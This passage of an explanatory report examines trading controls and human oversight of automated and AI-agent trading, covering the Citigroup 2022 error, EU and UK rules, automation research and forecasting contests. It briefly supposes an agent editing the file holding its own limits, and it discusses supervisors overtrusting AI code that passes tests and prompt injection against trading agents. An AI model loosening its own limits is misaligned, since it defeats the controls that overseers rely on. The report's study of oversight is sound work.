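The separation also depends on who can change the settings. RTS 6 requires firms to restrict and monitor critical access to their systems. If an agent could edit the file containing its own limits, it could loosen or remove them.

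Controls outside the model can still fail, as when a setting at Hygentra switched off the agents' stops. ESMA expects firms to test their controls before use, after major changes and after any incident that suggests a fault, and to count how often each control is triggered. If a control is never triggered, the firm may have set it too loosely or, like Knight with its $2 million limit, never connected it to anything that could block an order.

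### The British review of ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that mostly trade with their own money, and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on their own servers, so a blocked order couldn't leave the firm. The firms introduced new algorithms slowly, some starting with small pilot trades, and most kept complete lists of the algorithms they used. Their self-assessments had generally improved since a similar review in 2018.

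The weaknesses were mostly in testing and responsibility. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. It was sometimes unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. Some self-assessments left out whole parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing and compliance training. Firms that used outside algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed them.

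These results suggest that the firms were better prepared for a mistyped order than for several risks at once. A size limit can catch a typing error without a market simulation, but a firm needs realistic stress tests to find out how its algorithms behave when prices fall and buyers disappear.

The review provides limited evidence that the controls work. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, and did not report testing the controls itself. It gave no figures for how many firms had each weakness or how often a control had stopped an error. In reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA disclosed that it had required two firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances of progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). By September it had made no further data requests.

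### Limits on total exposure

Most of these controls apply to one order, one algorithm or one account. A capital threshold covers more, but it measures total dollars, not whether the positions would lose money together. The ten strategies in the earlier example hold $500 million of shares whether their correlation is 0.1 or 0.8.

The US threshold can also leave out a large part of a position. According to SEC staff, a broker should consider a customer's trading in all markets when setting the threshold, but only orders in securities sent to exchanges and similar venues have to count towards it. If a fund buys $4 million of shares and $20 million of stock-index futures, only the $4 million counts. If it buys $5 million of shares and sells $5 million of futures as a hedge, the full $5 million of shares counts, although the two positions largely cancel out. A fund that uses several brokers has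 a separate threshold at each one, and none of them necessarily knows the fund's total.

A firm therefore needs its own limit on its combined exposure. Suppose the fund with ten strategies limits a two-standard-deviation daily loss to $15 million. If the correlation between strategies is 0.1, the estimated loss is $8.7 million, which is within the limit. At 0.8, it is $18.1 million, and the fund has to reduce its positions. The limit protects the fund from a crisis only if the fund uses the higher correlation in its estimate before the crisis starts.

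Even then, the calculation leaves out forced sales, which raised the loss from $18 million to $54 million in the earlier example. RTS 6 requires firms to calculate their exposure in real time and to adjust their risk limits for how much their orders move the market at different levels of liquidity, but it lets them choose the correlation.

### When a limit blocks a hedge

Tight limits can increase risk by blocking trades that would reduce it. Suppose a dealer owns $10 million of shares and has a gross position limit of $15 million. As the market falls, the dealer tries to sell short $6 million of similar shares as a hedge. That would reduce its net position to $4 million but raise its gross position to $16 million, so the limit blocks the order. If the market then falls another 5%, the dealer loses $500,000 instead of about $200,000.

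A firm could exempt orders that reduce its net position from these limits. But if its record of that position is wrong, like the false count in the TradeTrap experiment, the exemption could let an agent keep selling without limit.

Splitting a limit between venues can block hedges too. A US broker may divide a customer's $1 million threshold into $200,000 at each of five exchanges. The SEC does not let the broker raise one exchange's share to use what is left at the others. A $300,000 hedge on one exchange would fail even if the customer had no other orders.

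Under the European procedure, people must verify and approve a blocked order before it is sent, which takes time. In May 2010, markets fell by more than 5% within minutes, according to the SEC. In a fall that fast, a price collar can cause similar delays if its reference price is a few minutes old, because it may reject a genuine order at the new, lower price.

ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure how their orders affect prices during the day and adjust their limits accordingly. That makes sense for a single firm, but in a crash each order moves the price more than usual, so many firms might tighten their limits at the same time. If those firms include the market makers that normally buy from forced sellers, prices could fall further.

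A firm can avoid some of these problems by leaving room for hedges. If the dealer above expects to need a $6 million hedge in a crisis, it can keep its ordinary positions below $9 million and leave the $15 million limit unchanged. It would make less money on calm days, but it could hedge without asking anyone to override the limit.

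## What human supervisors watch and why they miss things

Human supervisors have to notice orders that pass every automatic check but still make no sense, and stop a system when its automatic limits fail. At a large firm, the trader in charge of an algorithm shares this work with independent risk staff. The trader knows what the algorithm is supposed to do. Risk staff usually know less about it, but they have less reason to explain away a bad position.

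### A trading day

Before the market opens, both groups need to know what has changed since the day before. The British text of RTS 6, *General Organisational Requirements*, requires firms to tell the traders in charge, compliance staff and risk managers about any change to how the firm's systems work. A sensible morning check would also include comparing positions with the brokers' records, confirming that price feeds and alerts are working, and settling who is covering for absent colleagues. Staff can test a limit by submitting an order that it should block.

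During the day, the trader closely watches the orders, positions and profits of a few algorithms. Risk staff watch many desks at once for totals close to a limit and for signs of disorderly trading. Under RTS 6, the trader can't manage the risk staff, who need enough knowledge to follow up an alert and enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithm.

After an alert, monitoring staff often phone the trader first, because there may be a good explanation for a strange order. If there isn't, someone has to cancel orders, shut down the algorithm or withdraw from the market in an orderly way. Under RTS 6, monitoring staff are expected to start this themselves. Firms must also test their contact procedures so that people with the right authority can reach one another in an emergency.

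After the close, staff compare records, review the day's alerts and look for signs of market manipulation. Some firms may also wait until then to check their combined risk. RTS 6 calls for "continuous" assessment of market and credit risk, but ESMA's *“Continuous” assessment and monitoring of market and credit risk* (2017) explains that checks during or at the end of the day can be enough for the firm as a whole. Staff could therefore watch individual orders all morning before anyone looks at how the positions might lose money together.

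### How $58 million became $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but made an error that led to fines for the firm from the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning almost minute by minute. Because both were written to justify a penalty, they cover the firm's controls in much more detail than what the staff were thinking.

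The sale was a hedge. A client wanted to sell futures on a world stock index, and Citigroup would lose money on the other side of that deal if shares fell. One of the trader's usual tools for building a basket of shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader used the order-entry system directly. It had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for its quantity in index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the entry created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

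The trader did check the total, but in a box that multiplied the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the box showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. It displayed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant scrolling through another 39 screens. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every soft warning with one click, and chose the override without scrolling. One soft block set a $100 million limit on the whole basket, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no total because the price was missing.

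Hard blocks stopped 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. The trader then confirmed the remaining 291 orders by clicking "OK" in a second box, which showed their total value of about $196 billion.

Too many warnings can explain why the trader clicked through the first box but not the second, because the second contained a short table with a total more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The notices don't include the trader's reason for accepting it. Habit is one plausible reason. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had clicked through a warning that turned out to matter, and said that traders often received it because of problems with market data. If the confirmation box also appeared after routine orders, traders would have been used to clicking "OK".

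### Fourteen minutes of selling

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the firm's own algorithmic orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the soft warnings and confirms the order |
| 08:56:40 | A VWAP algorithm begins selling, and 284 alerts appear within six seconds |
| About 09:02 | An index of European shares is just over 4% below its previous close |
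| 09:07 | The trader notices a large, unexpected position |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the orders |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About 13:30 | The second team, having had no reply, tries again |

Seven orders worth $7 billion never entered the algorithm because some data were missing and some markets were closed. Together with the hard blocks, this stopped $255 billion, and the other $189 billion went to the algorithm. The algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, which gave people and other controls some time to react. Automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion after they had begun to trade.

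One of those controls suspended an order when the share's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% in March 2020, when COVID made markets volatile. The increase was sensible at the time, but Citigroup never reviewed it and nobody had the job of changing it back. The control caught only eight orders.

The covering desk normally monitored clients' orders. It received an alert for each of 284 orders worth more than $25 million, and its screen showed that they all came from one trader. The person on duty did not escalate the alerts. Prices fell as the firm was selling, but the desk looked elsewhere for the cause. It called other trading desks, checked the news and answered clients' questions about the market.

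The second team monitored all of the firm's markets for disorderly trading. Its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team knew about only a small part of the problem. The team sent its email 20 minutes after the selling ended.

The trader noticed the error while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk screen should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order-entry system, found the mistake and cancelled the orders after several attempts. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

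The same person therefore made the error, dismissed the warnings about it and ended the selling. Hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but the trader cancelled another 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion, that no control had yet stopped.

The selling lasted almost 14 minutes, at an average of about $100 million a minute, and nobody at Citigroup recognised the error for the first ten minutes. If the covering desk had called the trader at once and the trader had cancelled by 09:00, Citigroup would have sold roughly $340 million at that pace. The desk that should have been watching had also had a vacancy for a year.

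Citigroup later added a hard block on any basket worth more than $4 billion, which its New York desk had used since 2013. It also cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit would have stopped the whole order in May. But a mistaken basket of $3 billion spread across 349 shares, 50 times larger than the trader intended, could still pass both limits, and someone would have to notice the error to stop it.

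### Watching for rare failures

The failures at Citigroup resemble a problem that *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the work they understand and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens. People are bad at this kind of watching, and they get little practice at taking over because the machine does the ordinary work.

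Bainbridge cites experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. A US trading session lasts six and a half hours. Keeping a log is a common remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A trading screen is much busier than the displays in those experiments, so the half-hour figure may not apply directly. But on a busy screen, the important change is hidden among hundreds of harmless ones. Robinhood's notification after every agent trade could have the same effect on a customer whose agent trades all day.

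The speed of a failure also limits what supervisors can do. Bainbridge argues that people can handle a failure if they have several minutes to diagnose it. If it takes only seconds, she says, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the possible damage is unacceptable, nobody should build the system. By this standard, a person could have been expected to stop Citigroup's selling much earlier.

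Supervisors also can't check every decision of a system that works faster and uses more information than they do. They can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable. For example, nobody could have examined each small order that Citigroup's algorithm sent, but a person could easily have seen that $189 billion was too much to sell in a day.

### Trust in work that passes its checks

Supervisors may stop looking for errors once automatic checks pass. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who supervised an AI agent writing short programs. Each person completed six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests missed. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

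Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. After 79% of the failures, they still rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Rechecking only the work they had low confidence in would therefore have missed most of the failures. A trader may be similarly confident in a flawed order that has passed every pre-trade control.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. This is weak evidence that attention fades so quickly, because the second figure comes from six people and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% and 39%).

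Feedback may help for longer. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in their first three tasks and 51% after seeing how those solutions had done. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect as on tasks where they didn't (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), and they spent more of that time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A firm that judges its monitors by how many alerts they click on could therefore wrongly conclude that its most careful staff are lazy.

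The effort required also affects how well people supervise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when that took extra work. At Citigroup, overriding the soft warnings took one click, while reading them meant scrolling through dozens of screens.

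People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made their own identification, then saw advice, some of it from AI. One group switched to wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, but both rejected correct advice more often than that.

These findings are compatible. Participants in the second experiment had already formed an opinion when the advice arrived, but someone watching an automated system often has no independent answer to compare with the machine's. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they miss problems that trigger no alert. The Citigroup trader trusted the system too much in believing a wrong number in one box, then too little in dismissing hundreds of correct warnings.

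### Skill and context

Bainbridge warns that operators who only watch a process gradually lose the skills they need to control it. The first supervisors of an automated system may do well because they used to do the job by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. One AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything, though this is only one person's impression.

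The experiment offers somewhat better evidence that skill matters. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of trading, supervisors need to understand trading, and experience with AI tools won't replace that.

Supervisors also need to know what is happening that day. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Citigroup's covering desk took over less than nine minutes before the alerts began, and it didn't normally monitor suspended orders from the firm's own desks. Its staff probably had little sense of what an ordinary morning there looked like.

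### Two Sigma and the people who change models

Someone can also change what a system does without sending an order. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced a settlement with Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that relies on computer models. The SEC found that the firm had failed to properly address known weaknesses in its models and to supervise adequately. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

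In September the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former model developer at Two Sigma. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Wu secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had presented the models' forecasts as original, but the changes allegedly made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. As a result, the firm traded in amounts and concentrations it had not intended. The SEC alleges that this harmed some clients by at least $165 million and earned Wu millions of dollars in extra pay. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025).

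When one model copies another's forecast, their strategies become more correlated, which can make the portfolio riskier even though neither model looks riskier on its own. If two independent strategies are equally risky and one secretly starts copying the other, their combined standard deviation rises by about 41%.

Staff watching live orders would have had little chance of noticing this, because the orders would have looked like the models' ordinary output. A firm has a better chance of catching it by restricting who can edit a model, having someone else review each edit, and regularly comparing the models' forecasts with one another. Comparing forecasts works even if someone has hidden their edits.

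Limits need the same protection, because independent staff can't do much with a limit that the traders they supervise keep changing. According to the PRA, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed one size limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, and the traders didn't know they needed permission, so this looks more like poor supervision than misconduct.

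### Fewer and better alerts

The 711 warnings at Citigroup had one cause, and a single line could have replaced them by stating that the basket was worth $444 billion and its limit was $100 million. Bainbridge likewise noted that too many flashing red lights in a control room confuse the operator. Combining related alerts is safer than filtering them out, as Citigroup's second monitoring team discovered.

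Alerts also need to be ranked by importance. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring desk's software didn't link the two rejections or rank its alerts, so staff worked through them in sequence. They sent part of the purchase order again but found the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. The firm lost $2.7 million.

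A missing alert can be just as misleading. In January 2021, a change to Citigroup's order router accidentally switched off its check for duplicate orders. In May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one share. The monitors received no alert because the disabled check was supposed to send it. The exchange noticed the problem first. Sending a test order each morning that the check should have blocked would probably have revealed the fault months earlier.

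### Positions beside limits and intentions

The Citigroup trader recognised the problem within moments of seeing the right screen because the trader knew what the position should have been. The people monitoring the trades did not have that figure. Bainbridge recommends showing target values next to actual ones. A trading screen could do this for both limits and intended positions, but Knight's monitoring tool did not show even the limits.

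A firm could go further and make the trader enter the intended value of a basket before building it. Software could then compare that figure with the basket's actual value and block the order if they differed greatly. This should work better than asking the trader to retype the total from a warning, because people can copy a number without thinking. It would still miss cases where the trader intended the wrong value.

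The screen also has to make its own faults obvious. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but Citigroup's software replaced a missing price with −1 and produced a believable total. Leaving the box blank would have been much safer.

### Stopping without permission

When the exchange noticed the duplicate orders in May 2021, Citigroup's technology staff sought approval from a trading desk before cancelling them. The router stopped 18 minutes after the exchange noticed, by which time it had generated more than a million orders. At 600 a second, about 650,000 of those came during the 18 minutes. The PRA doesn't say how much of the delay was spent waiting for approval, but each minute of waiting would have added about 36,000 orders.

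RTS 6 gives risk staff the authority to challenge a trader, which is weaker than the authority to stop the trader's system before asking for an explanation. Letting monitors pause orders on their own would cause some unnecessary pauses, and a badly timed one could interrupt a hedge. An algorithm that has all day to sell a basket loses very little from a five-minute pause, but a market maker that stops quoting in a falling market could be left with a dangerous position. A firm could reasonably let monitors pause slow execution algorithms freely and agree separate rules in advance for market makers and hedges.

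Restarting should be harder than stopping, because staff under pressure to resume trading could restart the same fault.

### Rehearsed responses

RTS 6 requires firms to plan for failures, including missing staff, to test those plans every year, and to have a policy on when to use the kill function. A good drill would test whether staff can diagnose a problem as well as find the right button. It could roughly recreate the conditions at Citigroup: a holiday morning, the usual monitors away, a price feed missing, and covering staff who have to work out whether a market fall is coming from their own firm.

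A drill also lets a firm time each step. At Citigroup, the trader took three and a half minutes to find and cancel the order after realising that something was wrong. Practice might have shortened that, but the ten minutes before the trader noticed the problem offered much more room for improvement. A drill should therefore start with an ordinary alert among many others, not with an announcement that something has failed.

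Because operators can't rehearse every fault, Bainbridge advises teaching them general strategies instead of fixed responses, and notes the irony of training them to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's paper, argues that variation in how people work is an asset as well as a source of error. For example, the Citigroup trader found the mistake while looking into something else. Under a strict division of duties, the person looking at that screen might not have known what the position was supposed to be.

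## Do human traders improve the result, and who answers for it

The argument that people must supervise trading systems often combines three separate claims: that people judge combined risks better than software, that firms need people to stop faults, and that a person must answer for what a system does. Fund returns and forecasting contests are evidence about the first claim, and incidents like those at Knight and Citigroup are evidence about the second. The trader who ended Citigroup's mistaken sale only needed to know that the position was wrong, which didn't require judging markets better than a machine. Accountability is mostly a choice about rules, and requiring a person to answer for a system can make sense even if machines trade better.

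### Funds run by people and funds run by rules

Hedge funds offer a rough comparison of human and machine judgement. In discretionary funds, people make the daily investment decisions, while in systematic funds a computer follows rules with little or no daily human intervention.

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, compared systematic and discretionary funds using a database of more than 9,000 funds and returns from June 1996 to December 2014. They counted a fund as systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model", and as discretionary otherwise. They kept funds that had since closed, because leaving out failures would have made both groups look better. They then subtracted from each group's return after fees what investors could have earned from well-known sources, such as holding shares or bonds.

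The table gives the remaining yearly return and its volatility. The last column divides the return by the volatility. Macro funds bet on broad moves in markets such as currencies and bonds, while equity funds trade shares.

| Type of fund | Adjusted return | Volatility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
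| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

The systematic funds have the higher ratio in both pairs, but the gaps are small. With 18.5 years of data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.23, so chance could easily explain the gaps.

Some of the study's choices also favour systematic macro funds. These funds tended to gain when markets moved violently, a form of insurance that costs money in normal times. Harvey and colleagues gave them credit for that cost, which accounts for 3.2 percentage points of the 4.9%. They also didn't subtract the return from following trends in futures markets, because researchers documented that strategy only later. Most of the team had worked for Man Group, which runs systematic funds, so they had an interest in the result.

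Still, the study does not support the idea that daily human decisions improve returns. Investors seem to have believed it, since at the end of 2014 systematic funds made up 31% of hedge funds but managed only 26% of the money. Harvey and colleagues link this to "algorithm aversion", a distrust of automated systems that other researchers had found in experiments.

More recent results have been mixed. In the first four months of 2025, an index of systematic macro funds lost 6.89% while an index of discretionary ones gained 6.71%, according to the investment review Foresight (2025). The gap widened in May, when trend-following funds were down more than 11% for the year, according to *Trend-Following Hedge Funds Falter as Macro & Discretionary Strategies Pull Ahead*. Markets kept reversing, so programs that bought after a rise often lost money when prices fell again.

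The opposite happened in March 2026, when shares fell, gold lost 11.5% and oil rose 51.6%. UBS (2026) reported one of the worst months on record for funds that pick shares by studying companies, and described quantitative share funds as a bright spot. That month's oil shock is a better test of combined risk than most, but one month is weak evidence of skill. The two kinds of fund also probably held different shares before the shock.

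Human judgement doesn't protect a fund from forced selling either. Goldman Sachs described 7 and 10 March 2025 as one of the worst two-day stretches for hedge funds in years. Shares that had been rising fell by more than four standard deviations relative to other shares, and several types of fund had to cut their positions.

More fundamentally, none of these comparisons can show how people or machines would perform alone. People design systematic funds, set their leverage and decide when to switch them off, and most discretionary managers use computer models. The returns therefore compare two ways of dividing the work between people and machines.

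### When overruling a model pays

Fund returns can't show whether managers should override their models, because there is no record of what the models would have earned without the override. Cutting positions hurt managers in August 2007, but that was one week, and the market recovered unusually fast.

The arithmetic of a single override is simple. Suppose a manager closes a position because the danger looks real. If it is, the fund avoids a further loss L. If it isn't, the fund misses a recovery G. With p as the probability that the danger is real, closing the position pays on average when

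p > G ÷ (L + G)

If the further loss would be $10 million and the missed recovery $5 million, the manager needs to be more than 33% sure. If the fund has borrowed heavily and forced sales would triple the loss to $30 million, 14% is enough. But if other funds' forced sales have pushed prices far below normal, the recovery might be worth $20 million, and with a further loss of $10 million the manager would need to be 67% sure.

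A manager can therefore be right to override a model that is usually correct. But the decision depends on leverage, liquidity and what other funds hold, which both people and models estimate badly in a crisis.

A firm could measure how well its managers override the model by running the rejected trades in a simulated account and comparing the results with the fund's actual ones. Suppose overrides add an average of 0.5% to the fund's return, with a standard deviation of 2%. The firm would need about 64 overrides to distinguish that benefit from luck. At one a month, that would take more than five years, and the model, the manager and the market would all have changed by then.

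### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests provide a cleaner comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

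The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual people still took the top four places and six of the top ten this summer, down from nine of the top ten the season before. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. A firm therefore can't get good judgement just by averaging every model it can find.

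ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, several AI systems on it were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. This result is less certain because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

At the end of 2026, it is therefore hard to defend a general claim that people judge the future better than bots do. This does not mean that the best bots could manage a leveraged portfolio.

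Forecasting contests mostly score each question separately, but a portfolio's loss depends on which events happen together. Suppose two forecasters both say there is a 10% chance that shares will fall sharply this month and a 10% chance that the fund's hedge will fail. The first thinks the events are unrelated, so the chance of both is 1%. The second thinks the same shock would cause both, so the chance is 10%. They would get the same scores on the separate questions, even though the second thinks the fund's worst loss is ten times as likely as the first does.

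Judging combined risk means answering conditional questions, such as how likely a lender is to demand more collateral if prices have already fallen 20%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November, experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions. They wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person, and a proper test was still months away.

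AI has one clear advantage here, which is that it can easily assess every combination of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, more than a person would work through. This coverage doesn't guarantee that the assessments are good.

Errors also have different consequences in trading than in forecasting. A forecaster who is badly wrong on one question loses points and goes on to the next, but a fund with leverage of 5 can lose all its money in one 20% fall. A large sale moves the price, whereas a forecast doesn't usually change the outcome. The forecaster also never has to decide how much to bet or find a buyer in a thin market.

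These differences weaken the case for AI managers, but they are not evidence in favor of human managers. Human traders and risk managers have no comparable record of success on combined risks, and the banks in the ECB's exercise also had trouble with them.

### People who use AI forecasts

A person can improve on an AI forecast without being a better forecaster, as long as the two make different mistakes. A contest between people and machines therefore doesn't test how well they work together, which is the arrangement most firms want.

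Suppose a trader and a model both estimate the chance of a crash, and each is typically off by 10 percentage points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of their estimates is typically off by 7.7 points. If the correlation is 0.9, the average is typically off by 9.7 points, so adding the trader's estimate barely improves accuracy.

A trader who sees the model's answer first is likely to end up near the second case. The FMSB describes a hypothetical dealer whose software summarises client records and recommends prices, and warns that the trader may start relying on the summaries without using their own judgement. Asking the trader to write down an estimate before seeing the model's would help keep the trader's errors separate from the model's. But people who form a view first also reject some correct advice, as in the West Point experiment. A firm could reduce that problem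 by averaging the two estimates with a fixed formula instead of letting the trader choose between them.

### How many traders to keep

Large hedge funds are expanding their use of AI while worrying about this loss of independence. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* (October 2026) reports on the plans that executives from the three firms described at a conference in New York. Some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research. But Citadel encourages the teams that analyse companies to come up with investment ideas themselves and to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings.

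Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff rely too much on what AI produces. A partner at Bridgewater said that the problem of keeping autonomous agents from exposing a firm to security or operational risks was still unsolved. Both firms charge high fees for their staff's skill, so they have a reason to insist that human skill matters. But they could also lose money if they are wrong, and neither seems to be avoiding AI.

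St. Clair reported in November that traders think agentic trading is a long way off, but some of their bosses are less sure. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, markets heads at the German bank DekaBank and the asset manager BNP Paribas Asset Management named hedging, managing risk positions and trading bonds as work that AI could take over. The article quotes one senior decision-maker asking whether firms will soon prefer eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to ten traders.

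Forecasts are bolder in crypto. Alex Svanevik, who runs the data company Nansen, told Ang (*Who's trading your crypto?*, 2026) that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. He was talking about how customers place trades, not how banks staff their trading desks.

The team of eight agents might work well on most days, but it is weak when everything goes wrong at once. Suppose the risk manager needs ten minutes to investigate each alert. If the whole team raises one alert an hour, that leaves plenty of time. If a market shock triggers an alert from all eight agents at once, the last alert waits 70 minutes before anyone looks at it. Ten traders could each have checked their own positions immediately, although they might also have panicked together.

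The firm would also lose people who know what each position is for. An AI engineer can tell whether the software is running properly and a risk manager whether a position is too large, but at Citigroup neither skill would have been enough to recognise that a short position should have been a long one. A smaller team could partly make up for this by recording the purpose and expected size of every position, and by letting ordinary code pause all eight agents without waiting for the risk manager.

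The case for people is strongest when it rests on their knowledge and access. Someone who forecasts no better than a bot can still know what a client asked for, telephone an exchange or disconnect a server. This supports keeping people who can stop faults, even if they don't choose the trades, but it doesn't justify relying on them for failures that take two seconds.

### Named owners

Whoever is accountable for a system must fix it, explain it and bear the consequences when it fails. The FMSB says every AI agent facing the market should have two owners. One is responsible for the code, and the other, the business owner, oversees how the firm uses the agent and the risk it takes.

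The division is useful because each owner can miss something the other would see. Suppose a supplier updates an agent's language model and the agent begins taking larger positions. The code owner may notice nothing, since none of the firm's code has changed. The business owner sees the positions growing but may not know about the update. They need an agreed way to share what they see, and one of them must have the authority to stop the agent immediately. Otherwise, having two owners makes it easier for each to assume the other is dealing with the problem.

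Owners also need the means to act; otherwise, the firm has only chosen in advance whom to blame. The FMSB lists monitoring measures, alerts, manual and automatic ways to intervene, and reports detailed enough for timely decisions.

The FMSB says that staff who rely on a model should understand its intended use and limits, and that responsibility for errors cannot lie solely with a model. To supervise an agent usefully, its owner needs to be able to say what data it receives, which markets it may trade, what limits apply to it, what changed recently and what would make the firm switch it off. This doesn't require tracing a decision through billions of parameters.

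ESMA's position is that European trading firms remain responsible for software they buy from someone else. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, stated a similar principle in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, posted in May 2026. He said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and must tell investors how they use them, but that the SEC would not dictate which models they choose. Atkins was speaking for himself, not for the Commission.

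Some firms want more detailed guidance from regulators. At a March roundtable held by FSOC (2026), a council of US financial regulators, some participants asked for updated expectations on human involvement in AI agents, testing of generative models and responsibility along the supply chain. FSOC's readout of the meeting also records a preference for flexible principles over prescriptive rules. These requests conflict somewhat, because a flexible principle leaves a firm to find out afterwards whether its supervision was good enough.

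### Thirteen questions about retail agents

Atkins's principle is easiest to apply when a firm selects a model, connects it and trades with its own money. It is harder to apply in retail trading, where a broker may provide the account, an AI company may supply the model, and the customer may give the instructions.

On 23 June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened its platform to agents, House Democrats asked the SEC who would be responsible in such cases. Their letter (Foster and Sherman, 2026) put 13 questions to Atkins and requested written answers by 31 July. *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), from Bill Foster's office, names eight members of Congress behind the letter.

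Several of the questions concern liability. The letter asks whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, including those to supervise trading and protect investors. It also asks what liability AI developers have, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. Foster and Sherman note that AI companies have so far operated largely outside securities regulation, even though their systems make or enable investment decisions for the public.

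The letter also asks whether the SEC has required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size, and whether it has studied herding among agents trained on similar data. Another question concerns agents that act on invented facts, rumours or prompt injection (instructions hidden in text for an AI system to read). The last question is whether the SEC has enough legal authority or needs Congress to act.

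*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a 2026 post on the blog elmerdata.ai, found no public reply to the letter by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. That may not mean much, because the members belong to the minority party and can't compel an answer, and agencies sometimes reply to such letters privately. Atkins's remarks came before the letter, so they aren't a reply to it.

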